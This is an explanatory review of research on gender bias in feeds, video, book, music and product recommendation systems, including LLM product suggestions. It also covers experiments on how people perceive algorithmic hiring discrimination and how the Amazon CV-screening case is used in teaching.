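LinkedIn applies a looser fairness standard to people who read a feed than to people who post in it. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a check that the service meets a minimum quality for each group of readers. A feed could pass this check while showing women and men completely different posts. Ramanujam and colleagues describe a model that uses the reader's name, profile and past responses to posts, so both their name and their past behaviour could affect what they see.

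Most public concern is about younger users and video apps. For *Recommending Toxicity* (2024), Baker, Ging and Andreasen of Dublin City University audited TikTok and YouTube Shorts using ten blank phones and ten sock-puppet accounts, five on each platform, set up as boys or young men. They used some accounts to look for ordinary topics such as sport and video games, and others to look for content from the "manosphere", a loose network of influencers and forums hostile to feminism.

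Every account received anti-feminist or other extremist content within the first 23 minutes, whatever it had looked for. The amount rose quickly when an account watched such videos. By the last round, after about 400 videos or two to three hours of viewing, the researchers classed 76% of the recommendations on TikTok and 78% of those on YouTube Shorts as problematic or toxic. Most of these videos came from the manosphere.

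The rise in toxic videos after an account showed interest is more informative than the time to the first one. At the pace of this study, an account would watch roughly 60 videos in 23 minutes. If 5% of all short videos were toxic and the app picked videos at random, there would be a 95% chance of at least one toxic video among those 60. The 23-minute figure could therefore reflect how common toxic videos are on the platforms rather than a decision to show them to boys. But random selection could not produce a feed that was three-quarters toxic unless most videos on the platform were toxic.

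For *Safer Scrolling* (2024), Regehr and colleagues at University College London and the University of Kent used interviews with young people to create several profiles of teenage boys who might be vulnerable to radicalisation, with interests such as masculinity or loneliness. They set up a TikTok account for each profile and watched the videos TikTok recommended over seven days. At first the videos matched the boys' interests, but more and more of them expressed anger at women or blamed them. Misogynist videos rose from 13% of recommendations to 56% after five days.

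TikTok replied that it prohibits misogyny and that the method did not reflect how real people experience the app. The second point has some merit, because a researcher acting out a boy's profile may follow one interest more consistently than a real boy, who also sees friends' posts, skips videos and changes his mind. The interviews made the profiles more realistic but did not show how many boys behave like them. Neither study measured whether the videos changed anyone's views. TikTok could find out how often real teenage users receive such recommendations.

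Neither study can show that the platforms treated boys differently because of their gender. A girl's account that searched for the same topics and watched the same videos might have received the same recommendations. To find out, researchers would need pairs of accounts that behave identically and differ only in stated gender, as Zhang and Kuhn's fictitious job seekers did on Chinese job boards. If both accounts in each pair ended up with the same videos, the cause would be what they watched. Real boys might still see more misogyny than real girls, because they tend to start from different interests.

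## Shopping, book and music recommendations

A shop, library or streaming service can make less accurate suggestions to customers of one gender, or give less exposure to authors, musicians and other creators of one gender. Researchers have found both problems in public data. Most of these studies are dated because they tested algorithms from before 2011 on old ratings and listening records. More recent work examines whether chatbots suggest different products to women and men.

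### Pictures of women and men

Much of the older research concerns collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar histories bought or liked. If few women have bought a product, such a system has little basis for suggesting it to other women. Wan, Ni and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*, asked whether product pictures might partly explain why few women buy some products. An armband photographed only on men, for example, might put women off even if it would fit them equally well.

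The researchers used about 1.3 million Amazon reviews of 9,560 electronics products whose pictures included people. They used software to classify the people in the pictures as women or men. They had no record of customers' gender, so they inferred it from whether each customer mostly bought women's or men's clothes. This worked for only 11% of customers, who wrote about 174,000 of the reviews.

| People in the product's pictures | Reviews | Share written by women |
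|---|---|---|
| Women only | 65,846 | 52.0% |
| Women and men | 51,408 | 51.5% |
| Men only | 56,870 | 45.7% |

Women wrote about 8% fewer reviews of products pictured only with men than expected if pictures and customers' gender were unrelated. Chance can't explain a gap of that size in so many reviews, but the pictures may not have caused it, because sellers may use male models for products that men already tend to buy. Wan and colleagues removed products listed in Amazon's men's and women's categories, but they could not compare the same product with different pictures, and they draw no causal conclusion.

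Women who bought products pictured with men rated them about as highly as expected from the ratings of other customers and products. That is weak evidence that the products suited women in general, because women who disliked the look of them would not have bought them.

The study also used about 100,000 reviews from ModCloth, a women's clothing shop, to test the effect of a fashion model's body size, not gender. Clothes shown only on smaller models received about 10% fewer reviews than expected from customers who wore larger sizes.

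Wan and colleagues then used four standard algorithms to predict the electronics ratings. In three of them, the average error differed significantly depending on the combination of the customer's gender and the gender shown in the product picture. Predictions were generally worse for combinations with fewer reviews than expected, such as women and products pictured with men. When the researchers penalised one algorithm for unequal errors during training, the differences were no longer significant and its predictions became slightly more accurate.

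### Less accurate suggestions for women

Researchers usually measure a recommendation system's accuracy by hiding some of a person's past choices and checking whether the system suggests them. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared accuracy across age and gender groups in two datasets in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* They found that accuracy differed between groups, and that the smaller groups sometimes, but not always, got worse suggestions.

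*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2022) repeated the comparison with a different algorithm. It used records from about 359,000 users of the music site Last.fm (67% men, 24% women) and 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. On its main measure, suggestions were less accurate for women on both sites, though some other measures showed no significant gap.

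How much someone used the service predicted the accuracy of their recommendations better than gender did. On Last.fm, 16% of men but only 11% of women were in the heaviest-use group, so the system had less data on many women. But women may also have used the site less because its suggestions were poor.

Recommendations can differ by gender in popularity bias as well as accuracy. Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) found in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* that most of the algorithms they tested intensified this bias for women, suggesting popular music more than the women's own listening would justify.

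### Books by women

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2018) studied the effect on authors. They combined library records of authors' gender with 22.5 million ratings from Amazon, 1.1 million ratings and other actions from the reading site BookCrossing, and 189 million from GoodReads. They then picked 1,000 readers from each site and had four algorithms recommend 50 books to each reader, based on the books that person had read or rated.

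| Site | Women's share of books on the site | Average share in readers' histories | Average share in recommendations, by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30.6% | 39.4% | 36.5–40.1% |
| BookCrossing | 40.7% | 41.0% | 39.3–45.4% |
| GoodReads | 37.7% | 44.8% | 42.2–49.1% |

These figures cover only books whose author's gender the researchers could identify, about a third of those on GoodReads. On every site, some algorithms recommended slightly more books by women than readers had chosen, and others slightly fewer. The algorithms also recommended more books by women to people who had read more of them. The figures don't show that book recommenders in general disproportionately favour male authors, although Neophytou and colleagues cite the research as showing this.

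Algorithms that learned from star ratings sometimes did worse. On GoodReads, books by women made up 45% of readers' histories but 36% of one such algorithm's recommendations. That algorithm was also very bad at predicting what people would read, so a bookseller would have had little reason to use it.

Ekstrand and Kluver also rearranged the lists to include roughly equal numbers of books by women and men. For the algorithms in the table, the better of two methods reduced accuracy by 2 to 8%. Matching each reader's own balance instead reduced accuracy by about 4% at most.

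### Songs by women

A recommendation system can include women in proportion to their share of listening and still rank them below men. In *Break the Loop* (2021), Ferraro, Serra and Bauer tested a common algorithm on Last.fm data covering about 112,000 listeners and 33,000 solo artists. Women made up 25.4% of the artists it recommended, almost exactly their share of what people already listened to. But the first woman in a list appeared in about eighth place on average, while the first man appeared in first or second.

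Part of that gap probably reflects differences between listeners. In randomly ordered lists, the first woman appeared in about fourth place and the first man in first or second. The algorithm put both later than the random lists did. That would happen if some listeners got mostly men and others mostly women, but not if the algorithm simply moved women down every list.

*Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) also found that music recommenders can pass on the gender bias in their data. In a separate study, Ferraro and colleagues interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all nine wanted streaming services to promote women's music.

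The researchers therefore tried moving every man down the list by a fixed number of places. If men move down seven places, a woman in seventh place overtakes a man in first. They simulated 20 rounds in which every listener played all ten recommended artists and the algorithm then learned from the new listening data.

Moving men down seven places gave women and men a good balance of top positions over time, and reduced accuracy by 4.9% on average. Women's share of recommendations rose by almost two percentage points, to about 27%. Moving men down 20 places raised women's share by more than six points but reduced accuracy by 15%.

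Real listeners skip songs, and some might leave a service that kept suggesting music they disliked. In a later simulation, *It's Not You, It's Me* by Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, the re-ranking method affected fairness more than the assumptions about how listeners choose did. This makes the earlier result less dependent on the assumption that listeners follow recommendations, but the evidence still comes from simulations.

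### Chatbots that suggest products

A chatbot can suggest products to someone whose purchases it has never seen, so it may rely on descriptions of women and men in its training text. For *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for ten products for each of 15 groups, such as Asian women or white men. They collected 15 answers per group, 225 in total.

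One of their methods looks for words that occur unusually often in the answers for one group. Leaving out a small adjustment for rare words, the calculation for women and men is

$$z=\frac{\ln\frac{a}{A-a}-\ln\frac{b}{B-b}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{A-a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{B-b}}}$$

where $a$ is the number of times a word appears in suggestions for men, $A$ is the total number of words in those suggestions, and $b$ and $B$ are the same counts for women. If "shaver" made up 30 of 3,000 words for men and 10 of 3,000 for women, $z$ would be about 3.0, above the usual threshold of 1.96.

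Eight words passed the threshold for men, and they seem to come from just five products: electric shavers, fitness trackers, smartwatches, coffee makers and Bluetooth speakers. No word passed it for women. The paper's discussion says the opposite, that women had distinctive words and men had none. This is probably an editing mistake, because the words it gives for women are identical to those in the paper's table for white people.

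The other two methods also give only modest evidence of a gender difference. A classifier that predicted the group from the text averaged 70% accuracy for gender, with wide variation, compared with 98% for race. A comparison of word frequencies linked "rug" and "fragrance" to women and "sneakers" and "professional" to men. But that method ranks words by how much they contribute to the difference between two groups, so it produces a list even when the difference is small.

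The prompt may have created some of the stereotypes. The chatbot was given a group and asked why its members would need each product, a question likely to draw answers about gender or race. A fairer test would use an ordinary request, such as one for headphones under $100, and change only a name or pronoun. Researchers could then also compare prices, which Xu and colleagues did not measure.

A chatbot with access to a shopper's past orders could infer their gender even if they never mention it. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, gave five LLMs the real Amazon purchases of 1,781 women and 1,668 men, an average of 272 items each. The models predicted gender moderately well, scoring 0.67 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also exaggerated some stereotypes. Every model associated DVD players and vehicle lift kits with men, although women in the data bought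 these products more often.

Telling the models to avoid stereotypes made their guesses less certain but did not remove the associations. Luca and colleagues tested guesses about gender and did not test product suggestions, so their results show how a shopping assistant could go wrong but not how often this happens.

### Preference or stereotype?

*The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, a user study with 800 participants, found that women rated biased recommendations significantly higher than ones adjusted to reduce gender bias. Men had no preference. Teaching participants about gender bias made them slightly more accepting of the adjusted version, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

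A suggestion is easier to defend when it is based on what a customer has done rather than on her gender. Suggesting another romance novel to a woman who has bought five is a reasonable prediction, but suggesting one to a woman who has bought only books on military history is a stereotype, even if women on average buy more romance.

An accurate prediction about a group can still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women would buy a cordless drill if they saw it. If a shop with equal numbers of male and female customers shows the drill only to men, it is right that men are more likely to buy it, but it misses a third of the potential buyers. Purchase histories could help the shop find those women, and it would probably sell more drills.

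Purchase histories are also an imperfect guide to taste. If pictures of men put women off some electronics, women buy less partly because of the marketing, and a system trained on their purchases will treat that effect as a preference. A shop could check by randomly showing customers the same product pictured with either a woman or a man. If women bought more when they saw a woman, their earlier lack of interest was at least partly a response to the picture.

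Recommendations that accurately predict people's tastes can still disadvantage authors and musicians. A reader who prefers books by men may be happy with a list of them, while a woman who writes similar books loses sales. Ekstrand and Kluver decline to say what share of recommendations should go to women. Matching the gender balance of each reader's past choices respects readers' tastes but also preserves any prejudice behind them. An equal split gives women more exposure, though it makes the recommendations somewhat less accurate.

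### How much is at stake

A poor product suggestion usually does a customer little harm, because she can ignore it, search for something else or go to another shop. By contrast, a woman who never sees a job advert, or whose CV a tool rejects, may lose a year's salary. Product suggestions would do more harm if a system steered women towards more expensive versions of the same product, but none of these studies tested for that.

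Authors and musicians have more to lose than their audiences, because recommendations affect their income. Suppose 100,000 listeners each get a list of ten artists, and 20% play the artist in second place but only 5% play the one in eighth. An artist who drops from second to eighth on every list loses 15,000 plays. Although no single listener has rejected her, this is closer to losing work than to seeing an unhelpful advert.

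There is very little evidence from live shops. Wan and colleagues had reviews but no record of which products Amazon had shown to whom, so they couldn't tell whether women had rejected a product or never seen it. The book and music studies ran algorithms on stored data, and the chatbot studies did not involve a shop. Evidence from streaming is slightly better. Ferraro and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found gender bias in streaming services. One of these studies reported that women and mixed-gender groups were most common among the less popular artists.

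Outsiders could test shops with paired accounts, as Zhang and Kuhn did with job boards, but such accounts would lack the years of purchases that influence what real customers see. Only the shops have the records needed to check whether real female and male customers get equally good suggestions.

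## How people judge discrimination by an algorithm

In most experiments, people are less outraged when software discriminates against women than when a person does. The difference is moderate, and some researchers have found the opposite. Women's willingness to be assessed by AI also varies. Women applying for a technology job were more likely to finish the application if AI would assess it, but in a 2026 experiment some women avoided AI even though it gave them good scores.

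### Less outrage, within limits

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies with almost 4,000 participants in the United States, Canada and Norway. Most participants read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women because its first-stage screener gave them lower star ratings than men. The screener was an algorithm in one version and a human resources specialist in the other. The researchers based the story on Amazon's abandoned CV screening tool.

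In the main test of outrage, with 770 participants, average outrage was 61 out of 100 among those who read about the algorithm and 73 among those who read about the human. A randomly chosen person from the second group would be more outraged than one from the first about 62% of the time. The gap was not statistically significant among the first 240 people, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Checking the results before deciding whether to continue makes a false positive more likely, but the final gap is much too large for that to explain it. A smaller gap also appeared in a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population.

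The table combines results from three of the studies.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced motive of the screener | 59 | 75 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 65 | 60 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

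Using an algorithm didn't clearly protect the company from anger. Participants' outrage rose less when software discriminated than when a person did, but it ended at about the same level because they already disliked the idea of software screening CVs. The final difference, 65 against 60, could be chance. When other participants rated two companies side by side, they blamed the one with the algorithm slightly less for discriminating, but also gave it less credit if it hired an unusually high share of women.

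The liability result is less surprising given that the participants, all men, read that the women suing the company had to show discriminatory intent. The researchers did not ask about disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent.

Less outrage doesn't necessarily mean less support for corrective action. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who read about a biased algorithm were less outraged than those who read about a biased person, "Mr. Davie". But the two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, conduct an internal audit and try to hire more women, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The gap in outrage was larger among employees who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to cause it.

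### Is it because software has no motive?

Bigman and colleagues argue that people react partly to why someone discriminates, and that software seems less likely than a person to dislike women. The ratings fit this account. Participants who saw less prejudice in the screener were less outraged, and once the researchers controlled for perceived prejudice, it made no significant difference whether the screener was human. This is still a correlation, though, and people who are angry for some other reason may also be quicker to call the screener sexist.

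To test the cause more directly, the researchers varied who had written the software. Outrage averaged 5.8 out of 7 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, about the same as for a human recruiter. It averaged 5.0 when they worked for a company run by women that paid everyone equally. Participants may have thought that sexist programmers had put their views into the software, or they may just have been angry at the programmers' employer.

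Another experiment fits the theory less well. Some participants read that the algorithm was like a human being with its own tastes, and others read that it was a mathematical tool. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60. If perceived prejudice affected outrage as strongly as the correlation between them suggests, outrage should have risen by about nine points, but it was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving towards humanlike machines, which would cancel out the effect. This experiment did not test that explanation separately.

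### Do other experiments agree?

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people are less likely to see a gender or racial disparity as biased when an algorithm produced it. They explain this differently from Bigman and colleagues, arguing that people think algorithms apply the same rules to everyone and ignore who is being judged. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) reports seven studies in which people tended to assume that algorithms discriminate less than humans. Jago and Laurin attribute this to a belief that algorithms are more accurate and less emotional.

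These studies found effects in the same direction but measured different reactions. Bigman and colleagues told participants that the screener had systematically underrated women, then measured their anger. Bonezzi and Ostinelli asked whether people saw an unequal outcome as biased at all. Someone could accept that an algorithm discriminates without being very angry about it, or could see no discrimination in the first place. Both reactions may play a part, since Bigman and colleagues' participants also rated the algorithm as less discriminatory than the human, at 80 against 89, even though the two had done the same thing.

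The reasons also overlap, because an unemotional evaluator does not dislike women and one that applies fixed rules has no favourites. Researchers could separate the reasons by telling participants that software applied the same rules to every CV, but had learned those rules from managers who disliked hiring women. If people mainly care about consistency, they should still see the software as fair, but if they mainly care about prejudice, knowing where the rules came from should make them angrier.

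It is less clear whether women react the same way as men. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that members of stigmatised groups also saw less bias in algorithms. In Bigman and colleagues' British sample, the drop in outrage was clear among men but smaller among women, for whom it narrowly missed statistical significance.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli also found that when people did not see an algorithm's unequal results as biased, they were more likely to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against the possible discrimination. A person who trusts the software may conclude that it gave women lower scores because women are less suited to the job.

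#### Results in the other direction

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result from four studies with 1,252 participants. People saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The conference abstract doesn't explain why the results differ. People may judge software's motives differently depending on how a story describes the software, which would fit the large effect of changing the programmers.

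Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed people identical risk assessments attributed to either a model or a human analyst. Participants rated the assessments as less fair when they were attributed to the model, and biased errors tended to widen the gap. This fits the finding that people disliked software screening before they knew of any discrimination. An algorithm can therefore seem less fair than a person from the start and still provoke a smaller increase in anger when it discriminates.

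People's judgments also depend on whom they compare the algorithm with. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants saw more bias in decisions attributed to an algorithm than in decisions attributed to themselves, and were more likely to correct those attributed to the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues' participants compared an algorithm with a stranger, and people suspect strangers of prejudice more easily than they suspect themselves. A company could train a model on a recruiter's past choices and show the recruiter the results. The recruiter might then notice a preference for men in the model that they would deny in themselves.

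*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants. People of all political leanings condemned algorithms that favoured privileged groups and approved of those that ignored group membership, but they disagreed about algorithms that deliberately favoured historically disadvantaged groups. An employer that instructs a model to raise women's scores is therefore likely to divide opinion, besides taking a legal risk.

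### What people expect from AI in hiring

In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, 47% thought AI would do better than humans at evaluating all job applicants in the same way, and 15% thought it would do worse. But 66% said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Among those who saw racial or ethnic bias in hiring as a problem, 53% expected more use of AI to improve the situation and 13% expected it to make it worse. These figures concern racial and ethnic bias, so they don't show what people expected about gender bias. The survey also took place only weeks after ChatGPT's release, before most people had used an LLM.

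Surveys comparing women's and men's attitudes have had inconsistent results. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhang and Yencha in which women generally found automated evaluation of applicants less acceptable than men did. In a survey of job seekers by Avery and colleagues, men in science or technology were more positive about applying to employers that used AI than men in other fields, while women's stated willingness to apply did not depend on their field. A gender gap in attitudes could therefore partly reflect which occupations a survey covers.

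Answers also depend on what people were just thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study that asked people how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring by AI or by human recruiters. People who first thought about the limitations of human decisions viewed AI more favorably. Those who considered AI first became more critical of human recruiters. A survey that opens with questions about prejudiced managers might therefore find more support for AI than one that doesn't, even among the same people.

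Describing a tool as blind to gender makes it seem fairer. In *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), people rated hiring algorithms more favourably if told that the software ignored traits such as age, gender and race than if told nothing about its approach to fairness. Northeastern University reports similar research in which participants were told that ignoring these traits ensured equal treatment. Because CVs usually contain proxies for gender, employers may gain applicants' trust with a safeguard that has little effect on the results.

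### When people absorb the bias

Biased results can influence people who have no opinion about algorithms. The psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio tested this in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022). They showed almost 400 Americans sets of image search results for unfamiliar occupations, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). In some sets about 90% of the people pictured were men, and in others about half were. The researchers took these proportions from Google image results for "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality.

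Before seeing any pictures, participants thought that someone in each occupation was more likely to be a man. Those who then saw mostly men continued to think so, while those who saw equal numbers of women and men changed their minds. When participants chose between a man and a woman for a job in the occupation, those who had seen the balanced pictures were more likely to choose the woman.

The experiment is good evidence that the gender mix of search results can affect a hiring choice, because only the pictures differed between the groups. The effect would probably be smaller for nurses or engineers, since people have years of experience of seeing who does those jobs. Participants also chose soon after seeing the pictures, for imaginary jobs and without CVs, whereas a recruiter comparing two detailed applications would have much more information.

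### Will women apply if AI assesses them?

An algorithm may seem safer to women who expect a man to underrate them. Jago and Laurin found that people were more interested in being evaluated by an algorithm when they expected to be discriminated against. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) tested this with women in three online studies totaling 1,107 participants. In the first, unemployed women chose whether an algorithm or a person would evaluate their chances of finding work, and they were more likely to choose the algorithm if the person was a man rather than a woman. Women showed the same preference in the second study, which used a hypothetical job application. The third, about career development, suggested that women preferred the algorithm to a man because they thought it was more objective.

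That result doesn't mean most women preferred the algorithm. For example, if 30% chose it over a woman and 45% over a man, the difference would support Pethig and Kroenung's hypothesis, but most women would still have chosen a person in both cases.

Avery and colleagues studied real job applicants in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* Between November 2021 and February 2022, they advertised a web development job and told a random selection of applicants that AI would assess them. The others expected a hiring team to assess them. Expecting AI assessment narrowed the gender gap in completed applications by 36%, partly because more women finished and partly because fewer men did. It didn't reduce the number or quality of completed applications.

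The researchers then combined this effect with that of showing AI scores to human evaluators, who marked women down when they did not see the scores. Together, the two changes raised women's representation at the 90th percentile of applicants by 160%. The researchers calculate that AI would reduce the number of women among the top applicants only if the software were substantially biased against women.

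#### The experiment in which women held back

Irlenbusch and colleagues got a different result with 1,191 British residents. Participants did timed arithmetic, then wrote short answers about their motivation, strategy and performance, as if applying for a job. They could take a guaranteed £4 or apply, which paid £16 if their application ranked first out of four and nothing otherwise. Applying therefore paid more on average only for someone with over a one-in-four chance of ranking first.

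Everyone made this choice four times, once for each kind of evaluation. Either a human employer or GPT-4o gave the final score, alone or after seeing the other's score. When GPT-4o replaced the human entirely, the share of women applying fell by about a seventh, from 33.4% to 28.8%, and the share of men fell from 33.1% to 30.0%.

According to the paper's abstract, AI deterred women more than men, but the evidence for a gender difference is weak. Women's applications fell by only 1.4 percentage points more than men's, and the main text includes no test of that difference. A rough calculation from the reported significance levels puts the standard error of the difference at about 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

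The deterrent effect was concentrated among people who had avoided a competitive payment scheme in the arithmetic task. In this less competitive group, applications fell by about four points among both women and men. When a human had the final say, men's applications recovered almost completely, but women's did not. This matters for rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of hiring systems, because oversight may improve decisions without reassuring all potential applicants.

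The researchers scored every application, including those of people who chose not to compete, to compare what participants expected from GPT-4o with what they got.

| Group | Expected score, out of 10 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Less competitive women | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| More competitive women | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Less competitive men | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| More competitive men | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The less competitive women had the highest average score but expected one of the lowest. Their lead over each group of men was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the paper's tests, so it is safer to say they did at least as well as the men. Their average score suggests that many were too pessimistic about how AI would judge them, but it doesn't mean that each woman who held back would have won.

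#### What differs between the designs

| | Pethig and Kroenung | Avery and colleagues | Irlenbusch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Women recruited online | Applicants for a real technology job | British residents recruited online |
| Decision | Which evaluator to have | Whether to finish an application | Whether to compete or take £4 |
| Human evaluator | A man or a woman | A hiring team | An employer |
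| AI evaluator | An algorithm | Commercial recruitment software | GPT-4o |
| Women's response | Chose AI more often over a man than over a woman | More finished with AI | Fewer applied with AI |

The most plausible explanation is that women in the two studies expected different treatment from the human evaluator. Women applying for a technology job have reason to worry about sexist recruiters, and Pethig and Kroenung made the evaluator's gender obvious. An anonymous employer reading short answers about arithmetic may have seemed less threatening, so AI had less of an advantage. Irlenbusch and colleagues found some support for this when they randomly assigned whether evaluators would know applicants' gender. Hiding it made no detectable difference to whether women applied. If the women had feared sexism from the human employer, hiding their gender should have made that employer more attractive.

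Participants in every group also expected lower scores from GPT-4o than from a person, by 0.6 to 0.8 points on average. This looks more like a general belief that AI marks harshly than a fear that it is biased against women. However, participants reported these expectations after making their decisions, so they may have adjusted their answers to match.

Other differences could also matter. Pethig and Kroenung's participants could not avoid being evaluated, whereas those in the 2026 experiment could take the money and leave. Each applicant for the web development job heard about only one kind of assessment, while Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants saw all four, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. The job experiment also took place before ChatGPT existed. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

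The results for men are more consistent. With AI assessment, fewer men finished an application in the earlier experiment and fewer applied in the later one.

### Does hearing about a biased tool change behaviour?

Irlenbusch and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Ip in which knowing that a hiring algorithm might be biased by gender deterred qualified women from applying. Women and men both considered a gender-blind algorithm the fairest, and using one brought women back to the applicant pool. In an experiment by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, workers were more willing to choose an algorithm when they knew that it did not use gender.

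A news story about somebody else's tool may have less influence. Pethig and Kroenung argue that reports such as the one about Amazon have done little to change the belief that algorithms are less biased than people, and that women's everyday experience of discrimination by colleagues and managers outweighs such reports. That would fit their finding that women were more likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was a man. But they did not compare women who knew the Amazon story with women who didn't, so they can't tell whether the story had reduced women's trust.

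None of these experiments isolates the effect of hearing about a specific real case. Bigman and colleagues came closest by telling the Norwegian employees that the screener had penalised the word "women's", as Amazon's tool reportedly did, and by asking a later group to imagine that the discrimination had happened at Amazon. But everyone in those studies read about discrimination, and the studies varied only the screener or its programmers. They therefore measure how people judge an algorithm compared with a human, not how the Amazon case affects what people believe or do. Jago and Laurin tested general information about how algorithms learn from human decisions, not a particular case. The women who changed the gender on their LinkedIn profiles to male were acting on a belief about bias, but nobody recorded how many others had heard the same stories and done nothing.

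An experiment could fairly easily measure whether the Amazon story discourages women from applying for jobs. Researchers could randomly give job seekers an article about Amazon's tool, an equally long article about a biased human recruiter, or an unrelated article. A few weeks later, they could invite everyone to apply for a real job and vary whether AI or a person would assess the applications. If the Amazon article reduced women's applications only when AI did the assessing, it would have changed how women responded to AI. If it also reduced them when a person did the assessing, it would have made women more pessimistic about hiring in general. The researchers would also need to ask who already knew about the case, because reading about it again may have little effect on people who first heard about it years ago.

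## How the cases are used in teaching, campaigns and law-making

Many people first hear about gender bias in hiring software from a teacher, a campaign group or a politician. Short hands-on lessons can teach children where such bias comes from. People who retell the Amazon story often make the tool sound more widely used or more harmful than Dastin reported. The European Union plans to make developers look for bias in hiring software, while the US government is abandoning the kind of legal claim best suited to challenging such bias.

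### What courses cover

University teachers use the Amazon story as an example. Course folders at Emory University in Atlanta and Paris-Saclay University in France contain copies of Dastin's report, and one at the University of California, Davis, contains Goodman's commentary on it. The folders don't show what lesson the teachers drew from the story.

Surveys of courses don't show how often the case is taught, because they count topics, not examples. In 2020 Fiesler, Garrett and Beard analysed more than 100 technology-ethics syllabuses. The most frequent topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI and data science, according to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026). That paper also cites a study in which only 12% of technical machine-learning courses had any ethics content. Many students may therefore learn to build a CV-ranking model in a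 course that doesn't cover how such a model could discriminate. Grosz and colleagues proposed a remedy called Embedded EthiCS, in which philosophers and computing professionals design short ethics modules for existing technical courses.

Material for schools tends to start with words and pictures rather than hiring records. Science in School (2026), a magazine for science teachers, discusses AI bias alongside the stereotype that boys become engineers and girls become nurses. It describes a 2017 study in which girls from the age of six became more likely to think of boys than of girls as "really, really smart", and then began to avoid games meant for very smart children. The magazine suggests explicitly including women when talking about professions.

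### A hiring game with a fixed ending

*Survival of the Best Fit* is a short browser game about automated hiring. Its makers took a class called Politics of Code in 2017 and built the game with $25,000 from the Mozilla Foundation, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Survival of the Best Fit*. The player runs a start-up and chooses staff from two invented towns, Blueville and Orangeville. As the company grows, the player runs out of time to read CVs and hands the task to a model. The model supposedly learns from the player's choices, along with data from Google, Apple or Amazon, and ends up favouring people from Orangeville.

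Van der Laken's *Survival of the Best Fit* (2019) is a blog post recommending the game of the same name. In the comments, one player complained of hiring only people from Blueville and still getting a message about discrimination against Blueville. Van der Laken tried the same thing and got the same result. One of the developers replied that the game did respond to players' choices, but the team had partly hardcoded the ending so that new players would get the point. The bias came from the large company's data, and the developer agreed that the ending should make this clearer.

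A few dozen fair decisions have little effect on a model that also learns from a much larger biased dataset, but players could draw less accurate lessons. Those who notice the fixed ending could wrongly conclude that hiring models are biased whatever data people give them, while those who don't notice it may think that the model copied their own choices.

Teachers can make this flaw part of the lesson. Michigan State University's *Day 24 Pre-Class* (2024), designed by Emily Bolger and Rachel Roca, asks students to play the game several times and note what stays the same whatever they choose. In the next class, students look at how the makers constructed the game and its data.

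Trainers also use the game to make other points. Waag's *Survival of the Best Fit* recommends it for explaining to clients that well-meaning designers can still produce a biased tool. UVA Teaching Hub's *Understanding Algorithmic Bias* uses it to introduce bias in generative AI. The game is less suitable for that purpose because its model learns from hiring decisions, whereas an LLM can judge CVs without being trained on any such decisions. The developer's later training may also push the LLM's preferences in the other direction.

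### Rebuilding the Amazon tool in class

In *Case Study*, Haughey, Mann and Oca (2025) describe a lesson at Duke University in which students build a small imitation of Amazon's tool. The students first discuss the Amazon case, then receive 1,000 invented CVs, 80% of them from men. Women and men have similar grades and degrees, but the women have less experience on average and more employment gaps. They also belong to different college clubs and use fewer strong verbs.

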